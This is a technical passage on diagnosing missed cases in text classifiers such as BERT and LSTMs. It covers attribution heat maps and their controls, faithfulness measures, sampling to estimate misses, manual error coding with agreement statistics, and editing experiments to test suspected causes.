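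The integrated gradients and LIME rows use logits and the unknown-word token, except that the placeholder for BERT's integrated gradients is [MASK].

The length of the gradient, which researchers sometimes dismiss because it has no sign, was the best method on BERT for all three rules. It scored 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. On the LSTM, it usually found only one token when a rule used two, and when the rule used a single token, it found only 37% of those tokens in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

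Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. A score that worked well when computed as the gradient's length did badly when computed as the average of its entries, because positive and negative values cancel. This may explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averages, had found single planted tokens in SST only 12% to 13% of the time. LIME improved when it used 1,000 samples instead of 100, but 3,000 added little. On BERT, it usually did best when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, worse with [MASK], and worst when it deleted them. The unknown-word token appears during fine-tuning and [MASK] doesn't, so it may be a less unusual input for the classifier. This fits the concern that text with words removed is unlike the text the classifier was trained on.

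A perfect result on the single-token rule did not reliably predict results on the other two. On the LSTM, the share of tokens that gradient times input found fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the rule required a second token. This share doesn't show how far down the ranking the missed tokens were, so Bastings and colleagues also recorded how far a reader would have to go to find both. On the toxicity data with the context rule, a reader using gradient length would have to go through an average of 26 tokens for the LSTM and 2 for BERT.

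These figures come from a single training run for each classifier, and the study did not test attention, DeepLIFT, LRP or Shapley values. The planted tokens are also easier to find than most real shortcuts, because they decide the label every time and their embeddings are learned only from the texts where the researchers inserted them. A method that misses a planted token will probably miss subtler clues, but a method that finds one may still miss a shortcut that holds in 70% of cases.

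An engineer can repeat the experiment by training a second copy of a classifier with planted tokens and checking which method finds them. The classifier in use serves as the comparison model. As an extra check, the engineer can run each method on that classifier with the same tokens inserted in the input. A method that still ranks them at the top may be reacting to rare tokens in general.

### A model that has learned nothing

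In the random-model control, the engineer replaces the classifier's parameters with random ones and scores the same reviews again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the text or the architecture, because the new parameters contain nothing from training.

BERT's parameters are worth replacing in stages. Replacing only the classification layer breaks the link to the labels. Also restoring the encoder's pre-trained parameters removes everything that fine-tuning added. If the map still looks the same, it reflects what BERT learned about language in pre-training and little about reviews. A new classification layer can also reverse the sign of every score, so the engineer should compare the scores' absolute values as well as their order. Gradient times input includes the embedding itself as a factor, so words whose embeddings have large norms may keep high scores until the embedding table is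 replaced too.

Passing this control is weak evidence, because a method that assigned scores at random would also produce a new map each time. Scoring each review twice with the trained model shows how much the map varies when the model is unchanged.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, ran a related experiment with networks trained normally on data with nothing to learn. They generated 20-token sequences, such as random strings of commas and full stops, and assigned the labels at random. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT ten times on each of three such datasets and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. Without any bias, the top-ranked token should appear equally often at each of the 20 positions. They measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1.

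On the strings of commas and full stops, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients had a bias of 0.11 and 0.16 on the same networks. Because both methods were applied to the same networks, the gap between them must come from the methods. Part of the bias could still come from the networks, since a network fitted to random labels may respond more to some positions than to others.

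On all three datasets, the newer model, ModernBERT, had an average position bias equal to or lower than BERT's but a higher average bias toward particular tokens. With sequences of distinct punctuation marks, for example, ModernBERT's position bias was 0.06, compared with 0.30 for BERT, and its token bias was 0.29, compared with 0.19.

Kamp and colleagues also computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top token in those punctuation sequences. All the scores, including the plain gradient's, were between −0.07 and 0.01. An erasure score near zero can therefore mean either that the explanation is poor or that the network has learned nothing worth explaining. The easiest way to rule out the second possibility is to check the classifier's accuracy first.

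The biases were mostly milder when the network had something to detect. In a second experiment, the classifiers identified whether three-sentence texts described causes and effects, with an F1 above 0.98. Each text appeared with its sentences in all six orders, so the strongest clue was equally often in the first, second and third sentence. On BERT, the methods still chose words from the last sentence slightly too often, especially in texts without a causal statement.

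In the experiments with random labels, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset. An outlier therefore deserves suspicion, but as Neely and colleagues warned, agreement among the other methods doesn't prove them right.

### Rewording the review

Another control is to make a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "film" with "movie". If the predicted probability stays the same, the scores of the other words should too. If those scores change, that is a warning sign, but the explanation method isn't always the cause.

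Suppose replacing "film" with "movie" in "the film was dull and boring" leaves the predicted probability at 0.95, but the word the explanation method ranks highest changes from "dull" to "boring". The network may have come to rely more on "boring" than on "dull", since either adjective is enough for the prediction. To check, the engineer deletes each adjective in turn from both versions and records the change in the logit. If deleting "dull" lowers the logit by 0.4 and deleting "boring" lowers it by 0.3 in both versions, the adjectives' effects have not changed, so the method probably introduced the difference.

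The engineer should choose the rewordings before looking at any maps and report the typical change over a few hundred reviews, because anyone who tries enough rewordings on one review will find one that changes the map dramatically. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary attribution maps while the prediction hardly changed. Searching for such cases shows how much someone could change a map on purpose, which matters to an auditor who doesn't trust the supplier of the text or the model, but it is a poor way to estimate how maps behave on ordinary reviews.

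### Words that people mark

Agreement with human-marked words tests an explanation's plausibility. Papers often report it next to the erasure scores because it is easy to measure and looks like an accuracy score. In ERASER, attention agreed best with human markings on five of the seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, where a perfect ranking would score 1 for agreement, attention scored 0.417 and LIME 0.280, but LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

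Chen and colleagues compared three scores, all based on attention, on news sentences in which experts had marked the biased words. They used BERT and RoBERTa, a model with the same design as BERT but more pre-training. Their measure is the probability that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 0.5:

| Model | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient-weighted attention |
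|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 |
| BERT-large | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the highest average in every row, although Chen and colleagues write that no method consistently dominates. It was also highest for all four models after they retrained the models to put more attention on the marked words. Its standard deviation across sentences was between 0.25 and 0.33, so it still did badly on many of them, partly because experts marked fewer than two of the about 31 tokens in an average biased sentence.

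The retraining raised agreement between last-layer attention and the markings on test sentences from 0.492 to 0.575 in RoBERTa-base but lowered it from 0.523 to 0.476 in BERT-base.

To study faithfulness, Chen and colleagues masked the marked words, then restored the original outputs of the most influential attention heads and measured how much of the difference in predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences returned. RoBERTa's agreement with the experts was among the best, but restoring a few of its heads often recovered little of that difference. The experiment tests how concentrated the evidence is inside the network, using a separate linear classifier on the [CLS] vector. It doesn't establish which of the three maps is most faithful, and the study did not compare them with integrated gradients, LIME or any other method that isn't based on attention.

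### When faithfulness scores disagree

Even tests that leave human opinion out can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier rates "dull, not good" as unfavourable with a probability of 0.95, and the engineer wants to name a single word:

| Explanation | Probability without the word | Probability with only the word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
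| "dull" | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The word "not" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves "dull, good", but "dull" is better by sufficiency, because it can support the verdict alone.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity tests the sizes of the attribution scores $\phi$. It changes the input by random amounts $I$ and compares the predicted effect with the actual one, using a model output $s$ such as the probability of the predicted class:

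$$
\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]
$$

In a simplified version of infidelity that deletes one word at a time, scores of 0.45 for "not" and 0.05 for "dull" would predict the drops in the table exactly. Doubling both scores doesn't change the ranking, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency stay the same. But the predicted drops are now too large by 0.45 and 0.05, which gives an infidelity of about 0.10.

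Shanklin and colleagues sort eight criteria for whether an explanation matches the model into three groups. Some require the scores to predict how the output changes, others require the output to change when the chosen features are altered, and the rest require the chosen features to be enough on their own to produce the output. They argue that the criteria disagree because a list of important words doesn't specify whether the prediction depends on those words or whether the words suffice for it, not because of measurement error. No single test can therefore be right for every list, and the choice has to depend on what the explanation is for.

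Their main case is a US bank's procedure for choosing which reasons to give people it refuses credit. The law requires those reasons to be accurate. An engineer studying a false negative usually has a clearer purpose, which is to find the words that kept the classifier from detecting the case. The relevant test is therefore whether the probability of the correct class rises when those words are removed. A sufficiency test would suit someone who wants to show users a short extract that supports the decision. In either case, the engineer should choose the test before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is easy to pick the one that favours a preferred method.

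### Results that carry over to other classifiers

Raw attention has done poorly in erasure tests across several architectures. Serrano and Smith found this when they removed attention weights from recurrent networks, and DeYoung and colleagues found it when they removed words. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for six generative language models, using Zhao and Aletras's soft scores. Each result is the logarithm of the ratio of a method's score to that of random attributions, so zero means no better than random. On sentences that ended with a missing fact, last-layer attention averaged −0.04 and rollout −0.03, compared with 0.59 for gradient times input and 0.48 for integrated gradients. In Han and colleagues' deletion tests on BERT, however, raw attention did better than full LRP.

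Weighting attention by its gradient has helped in both LSTMs and BERT-style models. The LSTM evidence comes from deletion tests, while Chen and colleagues measured agreement with experts for BERT and RoBERTa. Adding steps to integrated gradients rarely helps. Bastings and colleagues found little or no benefit from using 1,000 steps instead of 100, and Aghababaei and colleagues found that using more than 50 hardly changed their deletion test results.

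The best baseline for integrated gradients is less settled. [MASK] was the weakest of the neutral baselines in Aghababaei and colleagues' tests, but in a study of BERT with planted tokens, it usually beat the zero vector, sometimes by a wide margin. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, so an engineer can't assume either result will apply to a new classifier.

LIME's rank also depends on the test. It had the best comprehensiveness on most of the ERASER datasets, but it was worse than the length of the gradient at finding planted tokens in BERT. In one of Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' three tasks, where the model had to connect related words across a distracting sentence, LIME's average of 0.48 was about the same as attention's.

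The plain gradient's results on BERT seem to conflict. Its length was the best guide to planted tokens, yet Kamp and colleagues found the plain gradient to be the method most biased toward certain positions. This may be because a planted token that always decides the label can produce a gradient large enough to outweigh the positional bias, while in a text without a strong clue, the bias may determine which word ranks first. An engineer who ranks a missed review's words by gradient length should therefore delete the top word and check that the logit changes more than it does after deleting a random word from the same review.

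## Sorting missed cases by hand

Attribution scores and erasure tests explain one text at a time, and only once the engineer knows the classifier missed it. In manual error analysis, people collect many false negatives, read them and sort them by what they have in common. They don't need to look inside the network, so the work is the same for an LSTM and BERT. Finding the missed cases is the hard part, because they are among the texts the classifier didn't flag, which usually nobody reads.

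### Estimating the number of misses

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000,000 comments for toxicity and flags 10,000 of them. Moderators read the flagged comments and find that 8,000 are toxic, so precision is 80%. To estimate recall, the engineer draws 2,000 comments at random from the 990,000 unflagged ones and has people label them. If 6 turn out to be toxic, then

$$
\text{misses} \approx 990{,}000 \times \frac{6}{2{,}000} = 2{,}970, \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{8{,}000}{8{,}000 + 2{,}970} = 73\%
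$$

Six is a small count, and another random sample could easily have contained three or ten toxic comments. The 95% range for the share of toxic comments is about 0.11% to 0.65%, which corresponds to roughly 1,100 to 6,450 misses. Recall could therefore be from about 55% to 88%.

The sample has also produced only six misses to sort. To find 100 this way, people would have to read about 33,000 comments. Sampling more heavily where misses are likely takes less reading. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged comments have a predicted probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and the other 950,000 are below 0.1. The engineer samples 1,000 from each group and finds 50 toxic comments in the smaller group and one in the larger. The estimates are 2,000 and 950 misses, nearly the same total as before, but the engineer now has 51 misses to sort.

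These cases carry different weights. Each miss from the smaller group stands for 40 comments, and the single miss from the larger group stands for 950. If that one is sarcastic and the other 50 are misspelt, sarcasm accounts for an estimated 32% of all misses, compared with 2% in a raw count. This estimate depends on one comment and is very uncertain, so the engineer should also read many more of the low-scoring texts.

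Sultana, Sarker and colleagues sampled in a similar way to build a dataset of discriminatory comments by software developers for *Automated Identification of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Discriminatory Texts* (2023). They used an existing BERT-based misogyny classifier to score 193,056 GitHub comments that contained at least one keyword from a list. They labelled all 5,506 comments with a probability above 20% and found that 1,019 were discriminatory. They also labelled 2,501 comments drawn at random from the rest, and 65 of these (2.6%) were discriminatory. At that rate, the 187,550 comments outside the high-scoring group would include almost 4,900 discriminatory ones, nearly five times as many as the high-scoring group.

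They also labelled 2,500 comments without any keyword and found no discriminatory ones. A true rate of 0.12% would produce this result about one time in twenty. At that rate, the 56.1 million comments in the archive they had searched for keywords would include about 67,000 discriminatory ones.

User complaints can also help find missed cases. In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) set their BERT-based classifier to a precision of 90% and found that it flagged 82.1% of the players reported for their chat. The messages of the remaining 18% are a good place to look for misses, but this method can't find abuse that nobody reports.

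A word list can also help find possible misses among the unflagged texts. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) compares methods for marking the toxic words in a comment. On comments from news sites, a ready-made list covered an average of 72% of the toxic passages, compared with 32% for a BERT model trained on social media posts. But the list also marked words in 80% of the non-toxic comments, so people still have to read what it finds. Misses collected this way will mostly contain explicit words, so they are unsuitable for estimating how common each type of miss is.

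Texts assumed to be negative can include many positives. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) sought non-toxic GitHub discussions for comparison by sampling from just before and after toxic ones in the same projects. They checked 230 of these by hand and found that 23 (10%) were toxic. This rate applies only to discussions near toxic ones, not to GitHub as a whole.

Most published error analyses avoid searching for missed cases by using a test set in which people have labelled every text. This reveals every miss, but the measured recall applies only to that mix of texts. Sultana and colleagues' best classifier, a BERT model, had a recall of 80% on their 11,007 labelled comments. They had selected many of these comments by keyword and by another classifier's score, so recall on ordinary GitHub comments could be quite different.

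### The procedure

Once the engineer has a set of misses, the analysis proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the misses. Mix in some positives that the classifier caught and some true negatives.
2. Have people label all of these texts again, without seeing the classifier's output or the original label. Set aside any "miss" that they don't consider a positive.
3. Read part of the sample and write the categories from it. Each needs a definition, an example and a rule for borderline cases.
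4. Have two people assign categories to the rest independently.
5. Measure how well they agree. If agreement is poor, sharpen the definitions and try again on texts that neither person has coded.
6. Settle the remaining differences by discussion or with a third person, but keep the original codes, because agreement after a discussion is no longer independent.
7. Count the cases in each category and give a range for each share.

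Including caught positives keeps the coders from assuming that the classifier missed every text they read, which would encourage them to find something odd in each one. It also shows how common each category is among the positives the classifier caught.

A sample of 100 missed cases gives only a rough estimate of each category's share. If 65 of the 100 fall into one category, the 95% confidence interval for its true share is about 55% to 74%. With 260 of 400, the interval narrows to about 60% to 70%. A cause behind 2% of all misses has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

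### Measuring agreement

The usual measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree. The expected share $p_e$ is what they would reach if each assigned categories at random but used each one as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In this invented example, two people sort 100 misses:

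| | Coder B: misspelling | Coder B: implicit | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: misspelling | 50 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Coder A: implicit | 6 | 15 | 4 | 25 |
| Coder A: other | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 71 of the 100 cases. By chance they would agree on 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of cases, so kappa is (0.71 − 0.445) / 0.555, or 0.48. Each coder put 25 cases under "implicit", but only 15 cases were in both sets.

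Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. If each coder puts 95 of 100 cases under "misspelling" and they agree on 92, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. Readers therefore need the full table as well as kappa, especially when one category dominates.

Agreement is often poor at first. When Sultana and colleagues' raters coded their first 1,000 comments into 13 categories, their agreement was 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also handles more than two coders. They discussed their conflicts, found that they had misunderstood some of the comments, and reached 0.78 on the next 4,406. They had disagreed mostly about the category and seldom about whether a comment was discriminatory at all.

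Some papers report agreement without correcting for chance. In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues, 2024), four evaluators judged each misclassified review. An answer counted as the consensus if it got more votes than any other, so two votes were enough if the other two evaluators disagreed with each other. The evaluators reached consensus on whether the model or the human label was wrong for 86.7% of reviews, and on the reason for 81.2%. But four people choosing at random would reach consensus 78% of the time on the first question, which had three possible answers, and 65% of the time on the second, which had six. A later round with ten linguistic categories is more convincing, because evaluators reached consensus on 86.5% of 52 reviews, while random choice would have produced it for less than 50%.

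### Three analyses of missed cases

*Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) was an early and influential analysis of this kind. The researchers combined several classifiers, none based on BERT, and read 200 of the toxic Wikipedia comments that the combination missed. Half contained no common swear word or hate term. About 30% contained rare words, including misspellings and slang, and the researchers doubted the original labels of 23%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a comment could belong to several categories.

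Misspelling was still a problem for BERT five years later. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 toxic chat lines that their classifier had missed and attributed 65 of the misses to misspelling. Another 25 lines contained implicit racism, ageism or sexism, and 5 were toxic only in context. The last 5 contained profanity that wasn't used in a toxic way, although the annotators had labelled them as toxic. Yang and colleagues don't say in their error analysis how many people sorted the lines or how well they agreed. The lines in their main dataset average about three words, so these shares may not hold for longer texts.

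van Es, Reteig and colleagues (2022), in *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*, give a fuller account of their method. They compared a rule-based program, a BiLSTM and RobBERT, a Dutch relative of BERT. For each medical term in a patient's record, such as "redness", the models had to decide whether the text negated it. A miss was a negated term that the model treated as not negated.

One reviewer sorted the errors of each model. The reviewers reused existing categories where they could, then merged and split them in two rounds of discussion until they had ten that applied to all three models. The table shows some of the shares among the misses:

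| Category | Rule-based | BiLSTM | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus sign used for "no", as in "pale-" | 27% | 8% | 21% |
| One negation for a whole list, or far from the term | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| Punctuation or missing spaces | 7% | 12% | 1% |
| Doctor expressed doubt, not a clear "no" | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Wrong label | 11% | 4% | 14% |
| Other | 15% | 9% | 14% |

The models' designs may explain some of these differences. Van Es and colleagues note that nearby words influence an LSTM more than distant ones, so it may miss a negation far from the term it negates. RobBERT, which can attend directly to distant words, had a smaller share of such misses.

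Other differences may come from the reviewers. Each reviewer sorted one model's errors, so only errors that several models shared had more than one coder. Kappa on those errors was 0.48. The reviewers most often disagreed about whether a case showed a doctor's doubt or an ambiguous sentence, so the higher share of doubt for RobBERT could partly reflect one reviewer's preference for that category. Having all three reviewers code a mixture of errors from all models would have avoided this weakness.

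### A large share of the misses can mean an easy category

The largest category in an error analysis is often just the most common type of positive. To find out how difficult a category is, the engineer needs its miss rate, which is the number of misses in the category divided by all positives in it. Sultana and colleagues could calculate this because their raters had assigned categories to every discriminatory comment before training any classifier. Their BERT model missed 286 comments in total. The table gives their miss rates, along with the corresponding counts and shares:

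| Category | Comments | Missed | Miss rate | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discredit (demeaning remarks without a particular aim) | 130 | 73 | 56% | 26% |
| Stereotyping | 24 | 10 | 42% | 3% |
| Sexual harassment | 23 | 8 | 35% | 3% |
| Sexual objectification | 660 | about 73 | 11% | 26% |
| Anti-LGBTQ+ | 339 | about 27 | 8% | 9% |
| Maternal insults | 191 | 6 | 3% | 2% |

"Discredit" and "Sexual objectification" each account for about 73 misses, but the model missed more than half of the comments in one category and about one in nine in the other. Someone who read only the misses could not tell that one category was harder for the model.

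Sultana and colleagues suggest that the model more often missed categories with few examples. This explanation fits stereotyping and sexual harassment but not "Discredit", which had the highest miss rate despite having more than five times as many examples as either. Telltale words may explain more of the differences between categories. Most anti-LGBTQ+ comments contained slurs, and maternal insults usually name a relative. The rates for small categories are also imprecise. With 10 misses out of 24, the true rate for stereotyping could be from about 24% to 61%.

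The same reasoning applies to the 65 misspelt chat lines. Suppose a classifier catches 800 of 1,000 toxic lines and misses 200, of which 130 are misspelt. If 520 of the caught lines are also misspelt, the miss rate for misspelt lines is 130 out of 650, or 20%, the same as for all toxic lines. Misspelling would then be unrelated to the misses. If only 80 of the caught lines are misspelt, the rate is 130 out of 210, or 62%, and misspelling may well be a cause. In both cases, 65% of the missed lines are misspelt.

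If an analysis covers only the misses, the engineer can still estimate each category's miss rate by having someone code a random sample of caught positives with the same categories. A category's share of the misses is the most that a perfect fix for it could recover, while its miss rate shows whether the classifier is unusually bad at that category.

### Wrong labels

In some apparent false negatives, the classifier is right and the label is wrong. Such cases can make up a large share of the errors even when most labels are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test texts have a wrong label, and the classifier gives the true class for 95% of texts. It will disagree with 19 of the 20 wrong labels and make 49 real errors on the other 980 texts. Wrong labels then account for 19 of the 68 apparent errors, or 28%, although only 2% of labels are wrong.

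De Andrade and colleagues trained several classifiers on vectors from a fine-tuned BERT, then drew 60 reviews that all of the classifiers had misclassified from each of three datasets. Evaluators attributed the error to a wrong human label in 33% of the Amazon product reviews, and in 16.7% and 6.7% of the reviews in two film datasets. One Amazon review labelled as positive said a rope "completely broke off" after a few months.

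These shares don't apply to errors in general or to whole datasets. Good classifiers will all miss a mislabelled review, so this selection favours such reviews. The evaluators also saw the human label and the model's prediction. Knowing that the model predicted "negative" may lead someone to read an undecided review as negative. Relabelling the reviews without seeing either would have been a stricter test.

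Correcting labels only among the errors makes the classifier look better than it is. In van Es and colleagues' study, 15 of RobBERT's misses had a wrong label, and removing them would raise its recall from 93.8% to about 94.6%. But van Es and colleagues point out that wrong labels also go undetected where a model makes the same mistake as the annotators. Correcting those labels would lower the score. A fair estimate therefore also requires checking a random sample of the texts on which the classifier and the label agree.

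Whether a label is wrong can also depend on the definition. Sultana and colleagues counted sexist insults aimed at software as discriminatory, although the guidelines they started from excluded them. They also labelled comments without the surrounding discussion, and acknowledge that some would not seem discriminatory in context. An error analyst who uses a narrower definition than the annotators did will judge many labels wrong, even though the annotators followed their instructions.

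### Categories made to fit

Categories written after reading a set of misses will fit almost all of those misses, so they need to be tested on texts that weren't used to write them. De Andrade and colleagues developed their categories on two preliminary batches of reviews, then excluded those batches from the main evaluation. When categories don't fit new texts, people label more of them "other" or agree less often on the labels.

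Categories are easier to check when they describe the text rather than what happened inside the classifier. Two people can usually agree that a comment is misspelt, and they can look for misspellings among the caught comments too. But "the model failed to understand the context" is a guess about the cause, and a coder can apply it to nearly any miss. De Andrade and colleagues' category "incorrect prediction despite available textual cues" has a similar weakness. It covered between a quarter and just over a third of the reviews in each dataset but mostly restates that the model was wrong, so the researchers sorted these reviews again by features such as negation, comparison and idiom.

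Many texts fit more than one category. The review "not a waist of time" contains both a negation and a misspelling, and either could have caused the miss. If coders may choose only one category, they will tend to pick the more conspicuous one, and the other will look rarer than it is. Van Es and colleagues suspect that such cases lowered their kappa. It is safer to let coders tick every category that applies and to report how often categories occur together. Researchers can then compute kappa for each category as a yes-or-no decision. Neither way of counting can show whether the negation or the misspelling caused the miss. To find out, the engineer has to change one and rerun the classifier.

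### Ready-made categories and tools

Using an existing taxonomy saves work and makes results easier to compare between classifiers. De Andrade and colleagues offer one for opinionated texts, with sarcasm, ambivalence, missing cues and wrong labels among its main categories. In their data, ambivalence was the most common reason for errors on product reviews, while sarcasm was almost absent there but frequent in film reviews. The proportions found in one dataset therefore may not hold in another, even if the categories are reused. An existing taxonomy may also lack the category that matters most. For example, one designed for film reviews would not identify the minus signs in Dutch medical records.

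*OLEA* (Grace, Seabrum and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library that calculates a classifier's accuracy for each category of offensive language in English. It comes with two datasets in which people have marked features such as slurs, negation and altered spelling. Because the library includes the texts the classifier got right, its results are rates, not shares of the errors. For a category made up only of offensive texts, the miss rate is one minus the accuracy.

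OLEA can also separate easy texts from disputed ones. Grace and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model for offensive language and found that it was right on 70.2% of texts whose annotators had all agreed, but on only 49.9% of the others. In disputed texts, an apparent miss may be due to the label as much as to the classifier. Most of OLEA's analyses require categories that someone has already marked. On an engineer's own data, it can compare texts by length or by whether they contain a given string, but it can't discover an unexpected type of error. One of its two datasets, HateCheck, consists of short constructed test cases, so a miss rate on it doesn't predict how many real comments the classifier will miss.

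*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) addresses the vagueness of categories by having users define each one as a rule in a small query language, for example "contains a negation word and has fewer than ten words". The tool applies the rule to the whole dataset, including texts the model got right, so users can calculate a miss rate for each category. Anyone who repeats the analysis with the same rules gets the same groups. Errudite can also rewrite texts by rule to test whether a suspected cause matters. However, a category must be something a rule can detect, such as length or negation words, which generally excludes sarcasm.

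### Letting software form the groups

Clustering needs no categories in advance. The software turns each misclassified text into a vector and groups texts whose vectors are close together, and a person then tries to name what each group has in common. Otey, Biester and Wilson (2025), in *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection*, tested how much sense such groups make to people. They took 196 errors by an English classifier and 106 by an Arabic one, and clustered them using four kinds of vector. Evaluators then saw four texts from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time:

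| Vectors used for clustering | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's final [CLS] vector | 27.8% | 15.8% |
| Sentence-BERT, a model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors | 67.6% | 12.5% |
| Sentence-BERT applied to a language model's description of the text | 34.3% | 31.6% |
| Text and description combined | 67.6% | 17.6% |

Error-analysis tools often use the [CLS] vector, but here it produced groups that people could barely recognise. About 97% of the English errors were in a cluster where most texts had the same predicted label. The clusters therefore mostly separated false negatives from false positives, as scatter plots of final vectors do.

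Sentence-BERT worked much better in English, where its clusters mostly followed the group a text was about, such as a religion or a nationality. This can help an engineer notice that many misses concern one group. But the clusters contain only errors, so a large one may simply reflect a common topic, and the engineer still has to compare it with the texts the classifier caught. A shared topic may also not be why the texts were missed. There were only 106 Arabic errors, so the differences between the Arabic results could easily be chance.

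### Language models as coders

Researchers have begun to use large language models to suggest reasons for errors. Otey and colleagues gave a language model each misclassified text with its correct and predicted labels, and asked which features might have led to the mistake. For one short English comment, it listed a misspelling, an abbreviation, the question form, the punctuation and a comparison. Any of these could have mattered, but the language model had no access to the classifier, so its answers are plausible guesses. In English, clusters based on such lists made less sense to people than clusters based on the texts alone, and combining the lists with the texts did not help.

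Language models also help with the labelling that comes before an error analysis. Imran and colleagues used GPT-4o to find toxic comments in GitHub discussions that people had already marked as uncivil. Two of the researchers reviewed all 832 comments it flagged, agreeing with a kappa of 0.78. Because they reviewed only flagged comments, they could catch those GPT-4o wrongly flagged but not those it missed. An engineer who uses a language model to search for a classifier's misses has the same problem, and also needs to review a random sample of the texts the language model did not flag.

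Neither of these checks measured how often a language model and a person put the same miss into the same category. An engineer can measure this by treating the language model as a third coder. It receives the written category definitions and about 100 misses that two people have coded independently, but not their codes or the classifier's prediction. If the two people reach a kappa of 0.70 with each other and the language model reaches only 0.40 with each of them, it isn't ready to code the rest. If the values are similar, the engineer can use it on a larger sample, with spot checks for each category, since good agreement on misspellings can hide poor agreement on sarcasm. Running the language model twice shows only whether it is consistent, because it may make the same mistake both times.

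## Finding out why a case was missed

An error category such as "misspelt" describes a missed text but doesn't show that the misspelling caused the miss. An engineer can check by correcting the spelling and running the classifier again. Heat maps can help the engineer choose what to edit, but maps of missed cases are easy to misread.

### How a map of a missed case can mislead

Suppose an LSTM classifier with attention misses the toxic comment "you lot are absolute wombats". Its attention layer gives "absolute" a score of 0.9 and the other words scores of 0.1 or 0.2. After the softmax, "absolute" has a weight of 0.35, and each of the other words has 0.16 or 0.17. Lowering all five scores by 10 would produce the same weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Since the weights must sum to 1, the map highlights some words even if the network detected no toxicity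 in any of them.

Attribution scores such as integrated gradients don't have this constraint, so every word can score close to zero. Many programs still scale the colours to the largest score, so the engineer should print the scores and their total next to the map. If all five words score between −0.1 and +0.1, the classifier probably treated almost nothing in the comment as evidence for or against toxicity.

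For a comment such as "you idiots, love you all", the attributions may instead be +2.5 for "idiots" and −3.1 for "love". In that case the insult raised the logit, but "love" lowered it by more. The engineer would then try removing "love", rather than substituting a more familiar insult as in the wombat comment.

It is also easy to explain the wrong class. With two classes, a signed map of the difference between the logits covers both. With three or more classes, a map for the predicted class and a map for the missed class can highlight different words. In this invented example, a classifier sorts customer messages into billing, complaints and technical faults, and it files the billing message "refund my damn order" under complaints:

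| Word | Billing | Complaint | Technical fault | Billing minus complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | +2.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| my | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| damn | 0.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| order | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.7 | +3.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Many tools explain the predicted class by default. Here that is complaints, and its map would be darkest on "refund", although "refund" favoured billing over complaints. The map for billing contains no negative scores, so it does not show what caused the error. Only the last column shows that "damn" tipped the decision towards complaints.

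### Testing a suspected cause by editing

Even the right map only suggests a cause. To test it, the engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the suspected cause and the result that would count against it.
2. Edit only that feature in each missed text. Ask someone who hasn't seen the classifier's outputs to confirm that the text still belongs to the sought class.
3. Run the same classifier on the edited texts at the same threshold, and record the logits as well as the decisions.
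4. Go back to the original texts and make an equally large edit elsewhere in each one, where it shouldn't matter.
5. Compare the two sets of results.

The control edits matter because some missed texts are so close to the threshold that almost any change could push them over it.

Suppose an engineer reads 100 missed chat lines and blames misspelling for 65 of them, the same number as in Yang and colleagues' study of in-game chat. When the engineer corrects the spelling, the classifier catches 40 of the 65. As a control, the engineer replaces an equal number of correctly spelt, neutral words with synonyms of similar length, such as "game" with "match", and the classifier catches 5.

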